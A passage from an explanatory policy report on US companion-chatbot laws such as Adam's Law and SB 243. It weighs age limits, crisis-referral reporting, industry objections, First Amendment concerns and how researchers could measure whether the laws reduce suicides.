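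Age limits may also take support away from isolated teenagers. A 15-year-old with nobody else to confide in could lose the only place where they would be told about a crisis line. Adam's Law partly meets this objection because it lets operators admit children if they add protections. But those protections cost money, and an operator that excludes children has to do much less to comply. Excluding children from a dangerous app may do more good than harm, but that is much less likely with a chatbot that usually answers well.

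Rules can also reward companies for paperwork. SB 243 will require operators to report how many crisis referrals they issue. A rise could mean that more users are in distress, that more people use the product, or that the software has become more sensitive. A company could also double its count by showing each notice twice. JCOTS nevertheless recommends reporting requirements, because companies hold most of the information and researchers need it. Its suggestions include reporting the conditions under which chatbots make referrals and the cases in which they respond badly, which is more useful than a count alone.

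Industry groups object to the cost and to particular provisions. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called an early version of Adam's Law an important step in the right direction but opposed it unless legislators amended it. A California State Assembly analysis of a companion bill records one complaint that it would burden startups disproportionately and another, from a children's advocacy group, that it did not go far enough. Large companies can spread the cost of an audit over many more users, so regulators could scale some duties to a company's size, but they would need to be careful because a small companion app can be more dangerous than a large general chatbot.

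Companies might also argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers a chatbot's answers or a user's right to read them. In August, JCOTS thought it was too early to know whether anyone would challenge the state laws on these grounds. It advises regulating design features rather than content. A court could still object to a rule about break reminders or memory, but such a rule should be easier to defend than one about which opinions a chatbot may express.

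### Looking for an effect on injuries

No study yet appears to have measured whether a chatbot law, lawsuit or age limit has reduced injuries or deaths. Nepal et al. and Liao et al. scored what chatbots wrote. JCOTS, which recommends legislation, called the available policy solutions "untested".

Researchers would learn more from cases in which a hospital or clinic recorded that the patient had been using a chatbot heavily than from total suicide figures. Suppose a state has 4,000 suicides a year, chatbots contribute to 40 of them, and a new law prevents 20 of those 40. The total would fall by 20, but chance alone would typically move it by about 63.

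State laws on companion chatbots take effect at different times. New York, California and Hawaii already have laws in force, and nine other states will follow in 2027. Researchers could check whether cases of harm become rarer in each state after its law takes effect, relative to states whose laws have not yet begun. If companies make the same changes nationwide, however, the states will have similar results even if the laws are working.

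Unless hospitals begin recording chatbot use before the 2027 laws take effect, there will be no earlier figures to compare with later ones. JCOTS suggests that Virginia collect data from its local mental health agencies on crises linked to digital harms. In Congress, the proposed SAFE BOTs Act would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. It would also block states from passing their own laws on the matters it covers, which could remove the differences that make it possible to compare states.
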